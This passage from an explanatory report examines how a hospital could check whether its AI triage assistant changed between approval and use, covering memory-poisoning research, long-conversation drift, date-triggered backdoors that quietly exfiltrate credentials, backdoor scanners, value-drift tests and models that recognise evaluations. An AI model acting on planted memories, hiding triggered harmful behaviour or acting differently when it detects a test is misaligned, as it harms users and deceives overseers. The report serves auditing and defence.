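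The hospital should therefore record the prompts it used, when it sent them, and which changes the test could have detected, with the probability of detecting each. It can then say that a change of that kind and size is unlikely on similar prompts sent at similar times. It cannot extend this conclusion to hours when it sent no queries, to users whom the provider may treat differently, or to files and settings whose effects did not show in the answers.

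An alarm from a two-sample test also does not show which component changed or whether patients are worse off. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, argues that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that customers can check whether their own uses are affected. A hospital could run a cheap test every hour and repeat the board's approval cases whenever the test raises an alarm. Those cases, along with tests of the assistant's values, would show whether it still assigns urgency as the board expects.

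None of this settles the disputed rating of 1 June. The hospital could send the man's notes to the assistant a hundred times and learn how often it rates him as able to wait. But the hospital has no March answers to those notes for comparison, and can get them only if the provider still offers the March version.

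## Why an unchanged model can still behave differently

Suppose the hospital has proof, which no outside test can provide, that the model used to rate the man with chest pain on 1 June is the one the board approved on 1 March. The assistant may still have treated him differently from similar patients in the spring, because its behavior also depends on the model's input.

### From proof to conduct

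The argument from an unchanged system to unchanged conduct has four premises:

1. The weights, including any adapters, are the same.
2. The serving process is the same, from the number format and sampling settings to the filters and routing.
3. The fixed instructions are the same, meaning the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools.
4. Everything else the model reads is the same: the patient's notes, the conversation so far, the saved memory, the date and any search results.

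Let *P*(*y* | *W*, *s*, *i*, *x*) be the probability of answer *y* given the weights *W*, the serving process *s*, the instructions *i* and the remaining input *x*. If none of these four has changed, every possible answer is as likely as before, apart from the small rounding effects of server load. The argument is valid, so only the truth of its premises needs checking.

| Premise | Evidence that can establish it | Where it can fail in use |
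|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Attestation, a re-run of the logged request or a proof of inference | A signed manifest alone does not show which weights the server used |
| Same serving process | Attestation of the serving software or an exact re-run | A filter or router outside the attested machine can change the answer |
| Same fixed instructions | A hash of the prompt inside an attestation report or a proof | The provider may keep part of the prompt outside the text it hashes |
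| Same remaining input | Hashes or logs of everything the model read | The input is rarely the same |

Good evidence can show that the first three premises are true, but an accurate log will usually show that the fourth is false because something changed. An auditor can make it true by re-running an old request word for word. A nurse at work, however, deals with new patients on a new date, and the assistant may have saved new notes since the old request.

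The nurse's impression can therefore be right even if every proof is valid. Suppose the assistant tells 2 per cent of patients with chest pain to wait when its memory is empty, and 40 per cent when its memory contains a certain note. In March no session contained the note, and in June one session in ten does. The share of these patients told to wait is then

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 per cent,

almost three times the March figure, from a model that answers every given input exactly as it did before.

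### Notes that persist between sessions

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use two formulas to describe how an assistant's software saves and reloads its notes:

*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = ρ(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U*(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, τ<sub>*t*</sub>)

Before session *t*, the retrieval function ρ searches the stored memory *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> for notes relevant to the request *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the software adds the results, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>, to the request. After the session, the update function *U* uses its record, τ<sub>*t*</sub>, to write new notes or revise old ones.

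Some notes record facts about the user and their preferences. In some assistants the model itself saves notes by calling a memory tool, and in others a separate program selects what to save from the conversation. Programming agents commonly read a file of standing instructions from the project folder at the start of each session, so anyone who can edit that file can change what the agent does in the next session.

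An outsider may be able to alter an assistant's memory without having access to it. If the assistant reads a document or web page for an ordinary task, the memory software may save a sentence from it as though it were the user's wish. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) cites two industry reports as evidence that this is practical. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported on malicious web pages in October 2025, and Microsoft's security researchers reported on planted product recommendations in February 2026. Yang and colleagues also cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on malicious software packages.

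Yang and colleagues measured how long the effect of a single planted text lasts. They gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and started a new session for each task. They placed the text in one tool result during the first session, so in later sessions the text could affect the agent only through memory. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and an unoptimised text.

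| Memory system | What it stores | Runs in which it saved some form of the text | Later sessions in which it retrieved the text | Runs in which the text affected a later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9 per cent | 89.8 per cent | 45.7 per cent |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.8 per cent | 86.2 per cent | 38.7 per cent |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts and relations | 98.4 per cent | 33.4 per cent | 24.7 per cent |
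| Letta | Memory in several tiers | 98.9 per cent | 64.9 per cent | 16.7 per cent |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8 per cent | 56.7 per cent | 14.5 per cent |

The weights were the same in every row, so the differences come from the software around the model. Graphiti, for example, nearly always saved the planted text but usually did not retrieve it. In one inspected run, it had stored the text exactly but left it out of the facts it returned for a later request. With four of the systems, the agent followed the instructions in the text in only roughly a quarter of the later sessions that retrieved it.

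Texts optimised for each memory system worked better, affecting a later session in up to 71 per cent of runs. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, every system retrieved the planted text less often, and with Letta it no longer affected any later session.

Pulipaka and colleagues found stronger effects. GPT-5.5 saved a planted memory in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts. When an assistant later retrieved such a memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model. These figures are probably higher partly because the researchers designed the later conversations to be relevant to the planted memory, while many tasks in *MemoryDojo* had little to do with it. Models also differ in what they save. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 planted memories that concerned an agent's actions.

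These experiments show what can happen after someone plants a text, but they don't measure how often people do so. They suggest that a planted note can last long after the session ends. *MemoryGraft* (2025), which studied planted records of supposedly successful tasks, concludes that the change in behaviour continues until somebody cleans or rebuilds the memory.

### Authentic records of misleading notes

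The hospital can protect saved notes from later tampering with a hash chain. Each time the software saves a note, it computes

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = Hash(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *note*<sub>*i*</sub>, *source*<sub>*i*</sub>, *time*<sub>*i*</sub>),

so each hash depends on all the notes before it. With the toy hash from the manifest example, and with the sources and times left out, the notes 1205, 3377 and 5120 give the chain 393, 79, 904. If somebody changes the second note to 3378, the chain becomes 393, 504, 270.

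An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute every later hash, so the hospital should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. That copy would also reveal whether somebody had removed the newest notes. The nurse or memory software that creates a note can sign it to make forgery harder.

With these records, the hospital can prove that the notes the assistant loaded on 1 June are the ones its software had saved. It cannot prove that the notes deserve to be there. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker never touches the memory store or its software. The software saves the planted text in the normal way, and it would sign that text as readily as any other. The triage assistant might hold these three notes, all with valid signatures:

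| Saved note | How it got there | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| This nurse prefers short answers | The nurse said so | Nothing |
| Chest pain after exercise can wait | The software summarised a remark about one patient whom a doctor had already examined | It turns a single case into a rule |
| Avoid emergency ratings when beds are full | The assistant read the sentence in a document that it was summarising | Nobody at the hospital decided it |

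The second note shows that no attacker is necessary. An honest summary can drop the condition that made a remark true.

Recording the source of each note helps because the hospital could then let only notes signed by a senior clinician influence ratings. But the source is easy to lose. Yang and colleagues found that planted text spread in all five systems, either because new notes contained it or because the software rewrote harmless notes to include it. If an agent acts on a planted note and then saves a record of what it did, the new note appears to come from the agent's own work. Deleting the planted note would not remove the new one. The software would have to record the original source on every note derived from the planted one.

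The auditor can test whether a saved note caused the disputed rating by re-running the request with and without the note. The same test can be used for any other component.

### Long conversations

The earlier turns of a conversation can have the same effect as a saved note. If a nurse keeps one session open for a whole shift, the model reads the man's notes after the notes of perhaps forty other patients.

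*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift in real programming sessions. Volunteers donated 57 sessions with agents, the longest containing almost 2,500 user messages. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence what followed. One question was which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh chat, a model would typically reply that it had no preferences, but after hours of debugging the same model might name Python and explain why.

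Another model scored each reply from 0 to 3, where 0 meant the usual assistant manner was gone and 3 meant it was fully intact. As a control, the researchers replaced the real conversation with meaningless text of the same length and structure. Drift is the control score minus the score after the real conversation. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points.

The drift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary, did not reliably undo it. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, although results from control exchanges suggest that the interruption may matter more than the reminder's content.

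The model was the same throughout and only the text before the question varied, so a change of weights cannot explain these results. Shuffled conversations and conversations from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the particular history of one session is not the cause either. The main scores measure manner, not competence, and the study did not test medical judgement. Agents that continued the same task with the real conversation made more accurate tool calls, presumably because they still had the details of the task. In ordinary chat without tools, some models ignored a formatting instruction and wrote much longer answers.

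The subject of the conversation seems to matter too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models moved far from their usual assistant state in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, but stayed within its range in those about coding or writing. This does not contradict the drift in *ContextEcho*, because the two studies measured different things over conversations of very different lengths.

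The hospital would be more concerned if the assistant drifted from the operator's instructions than if its manner changed. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found that models followed their instructions significantly less well within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation gets longer. If the triage assistant's prompt tells it to treat chest pain as urgent, that instruction could have less influence at the end of a shift than at the start, even though the hash would match all day. The hospital can avoid most of this by starting a new session for each patient. If it doesn't, the board should test the assistant in conversations as long as the ones nurses have with it.

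### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

When memory or a long conversation changes the model's behavior, the hospital at least knows which parts of the input to examine, but a backdoor can respond to a detail nobody considers important, such as the date.

The best-known demonstration is the Sleeper Agents experiment (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the researchers trained models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful in a different context, such as when the system prompt stated a certain year. The behaviour survived later safety training. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them, could even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

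Other kinds of training may remove such backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes similar backdoors built into two Llama models and predicts that a technique the original team did not try would have removed the original backdoor. It does not say that the original results were wrong.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, applied the idea to agents that use tools. They trained small public models to work normally until the system date reached 2026, and then to keep working but also send the user's credentials to an outside address. The models sent the credentials on at least 99.6 per cent of requests with a 2026 date and at most 0.6 per cent with an earlier date. None of their replies in the main tests mentioned this. Eighteen standard tests, including tests of safety, did not distinguish the altered models from a harmless model trained in the same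 way.

A customer who used such a model in December 2025 and again in January 2026 would see it behave very differently, even though every proof that its weights had not changed would be correct. The March board could have faced the same problem. If the server inserts the date into the prompt and the assistant contains a backdoor that starts in June, repeating the March tests with the March date would not reveal it. The auditor should run the same cases with the June date, and the board can test dates covering the whole contract period before it approves a system. These tests work only for triggers based on dates.

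A dishonest gateway between the hospital and the provider can also have a trigger. Xie and colleagues describe gateways that alter a reply only when a chosen keyword or tool name appears, or after a certain number of requests, so an auditor who sends a few test messages sees nothing wrong. Their attested gateway prevents this tampering, but if the model itself had a backdoor, the gateway would deliver its harmful answers unchanged.

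### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, given certain assumptions. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

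Their first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. The altered classifier responds to a digital signature hidden in the input. The tester would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The result rests on the standard assumption that such forgery is infeasible. Seeing some of the company's doctored applications would not help the tester produce a new one.

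The second result holds even against a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it has been proved only for two simple kinds of model. One learns from random Fourier features, a fixed set of randomly chosen wave functions of the input. The other is a network with one hidden layer whose connections are random. The proof for the first kind assumes that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve, and the proof for the second assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

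In both cases, the dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Such a model would pass a proof of training unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together.

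Both results concern classifiers, and neither shows that a language model in use today has such a backdoor. But Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Kaneko also shows that the commonest kind of backdoor cannot have this protection. In that kind, the attacker adds examples to the training data, and the model learns the trigger only from how those examples are labelled. If the training succeeds, the trained model is itself a detector for the trigger. In symbols, let *S* be the attacker's labelled examples and *B* a check of whether the backdoor fires. Then

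*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

tells triggers from ordinary inputs about as accurately as the backdoor does. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good detector. If the trigger rule is too complex for the defender to learn, the attacker's model could not have learned it either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of sixteen numbers, the attacker's backdoored models recognised it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the trigger depended on a secret weighting of all sixteen numbers, both did no better than guessing on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

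This gives the hospital only limited assurance. The defender in Kaneko's proof has the weights and a representative collection of triggers and non-triggers, and a customer of a closed model has neither. Collecting the triggers remains the hard part. The proof also doesn't cover a provider that edits its own weights directly.

### What detectors can find

Detecting backdoors without knowing the trigger has become easier, at least for people who have the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner was less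 reliable when the backdoor produced varied output, in this case insecure code, and reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six such models.

The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors, or 12 per cent. If the hospital had put the chance of a similar backdoor at 1 per cent, a clean scan would reduce it to roughly 0.12 per cent. A clean scan might be almost no evidence against a different kind of backdoor. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20 per cent.

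Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, point out that Microsoft's scanner works by extracting poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. They found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their method instead takes a second model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models many new prompts and look for those on which the models' internal activity still differs.

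On a reconstructed sleeper agent, prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on one measure of this difference, and prompts that merely resembled the trigger scored about 6 above. An investigator who does not know the trigger can therefore look for what the highest-scoring prompts have in common. They still have to work out exactly what the trigger is, because prompts that resemble it also score high.

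Pallakonda and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's actions before it runs. Their monitor needs no access to the weights. It caught every harmful action in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones, but all the harmful actions were copies of one command, so the test provides little evidence about other attacks. A monitor like this would also be less useful for triage, because a rating of level 4 is a normal output even when it is wrong for the patient, unlike sending credentials to a stranger, which is suspicious in itself.

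### Unchanged and sound

A system proven unchanged between March and June still has any fault it had in March. If the board's tests left a 5 per cent chance that the assistant had a dangerous fault, that chance is still 5 per cent after perfect proof that nothing has changed.

Requiring an exact match can keep a fault in place. If a hospital's software rejects any change to the weights or the prompt, it will also reject the update that corrects the ratings for chest pain. The board needs a way to approve a changed system, with new tests and a new baseline, as well as a way to detect changes it did not approve.

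Proof that the model has not changed is still useful after someone finds a fault, because what the hospital learns about the June model also applies to the March one. If the auditor discovers that the model underrates chest pain whenever a conversation runs past thirty patients, the hospital knows this has been true since 1 March. It can search its records for every patient the assistant rated late in a long session and call back those who were told to wait.

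## Comparing values and internal activity

Most updates change the weights, so the hospital will often know that its assistant has changed and need to find out whether it still sets the same priorities. General tests for changed output cannot show this, because they may be detecting only a change in tone. An update's subject matter is also a poor guide to its effect on priorities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model on insecure code made it say, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity.

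### Questionnaires, choices, dilemmas and audits

The simplest way to compare two versions is to give both a questionnaire written for people, such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each of its 40 items describes a person's goals, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person.

A model's scores depend partly on how the researcher words the request. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tried five wordings of each task. Questionnaire scores varied across the wordings by 9.3 per cent of their average, and decisions about concrete situations by only 2.5 per cent. This is a reason to use forced choices, in which the model picks one action from a short list. For example, the hospital's board could ask which of two described patients should get the last free bed.

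In an open dilemma, the model writes its own answer and a grader scores it. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) sets two values against each other and uses GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 6, how closely each answer matches each value. The researchers also told the models to play a person who favoured one of the two. For a given value, let *S*<sub>pro</sub> be the score when the role favours it, *S*<sub>neutral</sub> the score without a role, and *S*<sub>con</sub> the score when the role favours the competing value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value,

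*S*<sub>pro</sub> > *S*<sub>neutral</sub> > *S*<sub>con</sub>.

The weights of each model were the same in all three conditions, so a role in the system prompt can produce what looks like a change of values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in 21,008 answers from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. The answers often shifted substantially when the prompt named the user's country, asked the model to play someone from that country, or asked it to predict what people there would say. The hospital should therefore repeat its March questions in June with exactly the same prompt and role.

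In an automated behavioural audit, one model simulates a user over several turns and the researchers score the conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used 30 simulated users with different vulnerabilities and intentions. Each talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots included successive models from the same company, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5. Audits resemble real use more than questionnaires do, but they are harder to repeat exactly because the simulated user's messages depend on the chatbot's replies.

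### How much an unchanged system varies

A model's answers vary and graders make mistakes, so two measurements of one system rarely match. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, in which each system answers every question twice and the true difference is zero. One set of questions measures self-interest by testing whether a model declines resources, access or influence that its task does not need. The set has 30 questions in six paraphrases each, and the score is the percentage of answers in which the model declines. Across 40 configurations, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. A hospital that ran these questions once in March and once in June could not treat a 3-point fall as evidence that its system had changed.

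The paraphrases help separate the effect of an update from the effect of wording. Kaplan compares the two versions' answers to each paraphrase and averages the differences, so any wording effect that is the same for both versions cancels out. To estimate the error, Kaplan treats the 30 questions as independent, but not the 180 paraphrases, because a model's answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree.

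If SE is the standard error of the comparison, the smallest change that the test can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detection. Suppose the board's test has a standard error of 1.5 points, so it can detect a change of 4.2 points, and the June score is 2 points lower than the March one. The 90 per cent confidence interval is −2 ± 1.645 × 1.5, or about −4.5 to 0.5. The board has not detected a change, and any fall is probably smaller than 4.5 points. If the board fixed a tolerance of 5 points beforehand, the assistant passes. With a tolerance of 3 points, the board needs more questions. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

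Kaplan's 30 questions were enough to detect a change of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. Adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have, because the grader caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability. Detecting a change in the rate of rare faults requires a far larger test. A researcher needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish a fault rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent.

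### Changes between dates and versions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a large change in the behaviour of the model that OpenAI offered as gpt-5-chat-latest, although the name stayed the same. The test used 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, with a language model playing the user for 20 turns. The paper compares its own results from early October 2025 with results from the same benchmark in mid-August. In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In October the balance was roughly the reverse.

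GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a difference between the two test runs is less likely to explain the reversal. But the reversal occurred under a "latest" alias, so it does not show that a pinned model changed. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the developer interface as in the ChatGPT app, so a hospital should test its assistant through the software that nurses use.

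Over longer periods, the spread of a model's answers can change as well as their average. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), value measurements cluster more tightly in successive models from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The training that turns a base model into an assistant narrows the cluster and moves its centre.

Kaplan produced changes of known strength by training two small public models on 6,000 medical questions. Some of the answers were correct and the rest were subtly harmful. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers. Changes in self-interest score are in percentage points, relative to the same model trained only on correct answers.

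| Harmful share of training answers | Change in score, reasoning on | Change in score, reasoning off | Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 75 per cent | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2 per cent | 42 per cent |
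| 90 per cent | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 100 per cent | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7 per cent | 54 per cent |

At a harmful share of 75 per cent, the model gave harmful medical advice in 42 per cent of its answers with reasoning off, but a test with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change in the self-interest score. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly affected direct answers, because its examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to take effect again. It is not known whether larger models behave the same way. Providers sometimes shorten reasoning to save money, so the board should test the assistant with reasoning on and off, and record the setting in the manifest.

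An overall score can also hide a change in one value. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average across seven dimensions fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points. *Value Drifts* (2025) also found large differences between topics. When one common training method favoured supportive answers, measured support rose by 0.85 on a 0-to-1 scale for questions about abortion, but by only 0.25 for questions about family values. The board should therefore report urgency, deference to doctors and refusals separately.

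### Quantized models that pass the usual checks

Quantization changes a model's weights without new training. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) examined whether standard safety checks are enough for quantized models. The main experiment used the public model Qwen3.6-27B at precisions from 16 down to about 1.1 bits per weight. Two AI graders scored the same open-ended answers.

| Measurement | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
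|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 per cent | 97.8 per cent | 98.4 per cent | 97.7 per cent |
| Unbiased option chosen in multiple-choice questions | 97.2 per cent | 97.0 per cent | 97.4 per cent | 96.8 per cent |
| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, independent grader | Not tested | 23.8 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 26.6 per cent |
| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, grader from the Qwen family | Not tested | 4.2 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 7.8 per cent |

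The open-ended test used 320 prompts in eight languages. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara's article for a general audience, gives the example of a landlord who asks about late rent and mentions that some tenants are students and some are middle-aged. The prompt does not ask for a generalisation about either group, but the independent grader judged that about a quarter of the answers to such prompts contained a stereotype.

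A board that relied on refusals and multiple-choice questions would have approved every version. According to Ferrara, safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests and choosing unbiased options, so the desired answer wins by a wide margin and rounding the weights rarely reverses it. Training gives less direct guidance on avoiding stereotypes in a long answer, so the margin is narrower. For triage, the board should check the assistant's written explanations as well as its ratings.

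The study does not show that quantization caused the stereotypes. The open-ended test has no 16-bit result for the main model, so the original may have produced just as many. Bias also did not rise reliably with compression. The independent grader's figures are almost constant below 5.2 bits, and in a comparison of five model families the differences between 8-bit and 2-bit versions were within the margin of error. A second set of prompts did show a rise under both graders, with the independent grader's figure going from 13.5 per cent at 5.2 bits to 23.0 per cent at 2.8 bits. Ferrara calls the effect of compression provisional.

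Kaplan argues that a grader does not need to be more capable than the model it scores, because any constant bias cancels when the same grader scores both versions. The grader would still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. Ferrara's two graders disagreed about the trend as well as the level, which is a reason for caution. The hospital should keep every answer so that it can rescore the March and June answers with another grader.

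### Differences in weights and activations

An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to see which numbers changed and by how much, but this does not show what the change means. A large difference may be harmless, as when an engineer reorders the units inside a layer, while a small adapter can change behaviour considerably. Kaplan cites preliminary evidence from Fierro and Roger that harmful training may be detectable in weight differences.

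Activations are often more informative, because they show how the two models process the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) in five steps:

1. Both models read 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning.
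2. At a layer halfway through each model, software records the activations for the first five tokens of every passage. For each position *j*, it calculates the average difference δ<sub>*j*</sub> = average(*h*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>new</sup> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>old</sup>).
3. A technique called Patchscope translates this difference into words. It inserts the difference into a model that is processing a simple pattern of repeated words, and records which tokens the model then predicts.
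4. The software adds a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations while the model answers 20 unrelated requests. This exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.
5. An AI agent reads the results, can put a few questions to both models, and describes what the fine-tuning was for.

One of the models was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. Patchscope produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks and tripling the risk. The agent concluded that the fine-tuning had promoted speculative investing and that the model recommended extreme risks even outside finance. The agent got the highest grade without having seen the training data.

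Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases after asking the models at most five questions. An agent without the activation results did so in only 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover, and the agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on only 30 per cent of the models. If a provider had trained the triage assistant only on complaints about overcrowding, the method might produce words such as "beds" and "waiting" from text about gardening, and an auditor would then know which cases to test.

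The researchers attribute these traces to overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can predict them better by representing that subject constantly. When the researchers removed the difference, all three models they examined became worse at predicting the training texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing in unrelated examples weakened the traces considerably, even at a ratio of one to ten. When the two were mixed equally, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Broad training, the kind that produces a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that narrowly trained models make the method look more effective than it would be on realistic updates. A provider could therefore hide a change by diluting its training data, though in some models this also weakened the intended change.

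### Crosscoders and persona vectors

An average difference combines everything that changed into one list of numbers. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates it into features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept. It is a small network trained to describe both models' activations with one shared dictionary:

*h*<sup>old</sup>(*x*) ≈ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *a*<sub>*i*</sub>

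*h*<sup>new</sup>(*x*) ≈ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *b*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the strength of feature *i* on the text *x*, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> are the patterns that represent this feature in the old and new models. The crosscoder can use only a few features at a time. If *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is zero and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is not, the feature appears to be new. For example, an auditor might find a feature in the June model that is active on text about full wards and has no counterpart in the March model.

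*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways a crosscoder can make a feature look new when it is not. The pressure to use few features can shrink *a*<sub>*i*</sub> to zero even though the old model uses the concept. The crosscoder may also represent one concept with a single feature in the new model and a combination of other features in the old one. Researchers therefore strengthen a suspicious feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

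*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features that the models do not share. It recovered features that explained the known behaviour of all ten fine-tuned models in its test, while earlier designs succeeded on four to six. The ten models were also narrow fine-tunes. If the provider replaces its model with one of a different design, nobody can subtract one set of weights from the other, but a crosscoder can still compare the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) did this for a Llama model and a Qwen model, using 100 million pairs of activations.

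With persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the auditor chooses a trait in advance. They record a model's activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that do not, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction *v*. An update has moved the model along this direction by

*s* = (*h*<sup>new</sup> − *h*<sup>old</sup>) · *v* / |*v*|.

Suppose activations consist of two numbers and the direction for "plays down symptoms" is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the update changes the average activation by (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. A change of (4, −3) is more than twice as large, but its score is zero. The score on a persona vector can therefore stay at zero despite a major change that concerns some other trait.

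Kaplan used a related method by Nghiem and colleagues on the models trained on medical advice. When harmful answers made up 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the training data, the reading for power-seeking was 20, 49, 71 and 94 per cent of its value in the model trained only on harmful answers. The reading therefore showed the change that reasoning had kept out of the model's answers.

But training on correct advice alone had already moved the same reading about twice as far as the later training on harmful answers did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. A higher reading can therefore be a harmless side effect of training, so Kaplan recommends comparing it with the reading after a similar update on harmless data. All these internal methods require access to both models, so the hospital would need a provider or auditor who still had the March weights.

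### When a model recognises the test

Tests of values are useful only if the system treats a test case as it would a real patient. Kaplan cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Kaplan also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Test recognition can make two versions of a system look different when they behave alike, or hide a real difference between them. If the June version recognises tests more often than the March version did, it may look more careful without treating patients any differently. If both versions recognise every test, they may give the board identical answers but treat real patients differently.

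The graders rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. Kaplan replies that the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. The condition in which the models mentioned being tested most often, on 75 per cent of questions, produced no drift. Knecht and colleagues likewise found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. However, this evidence concerns unintended changes, and Kaplan accepts that it does not rule out a model deliberately hiding a change.

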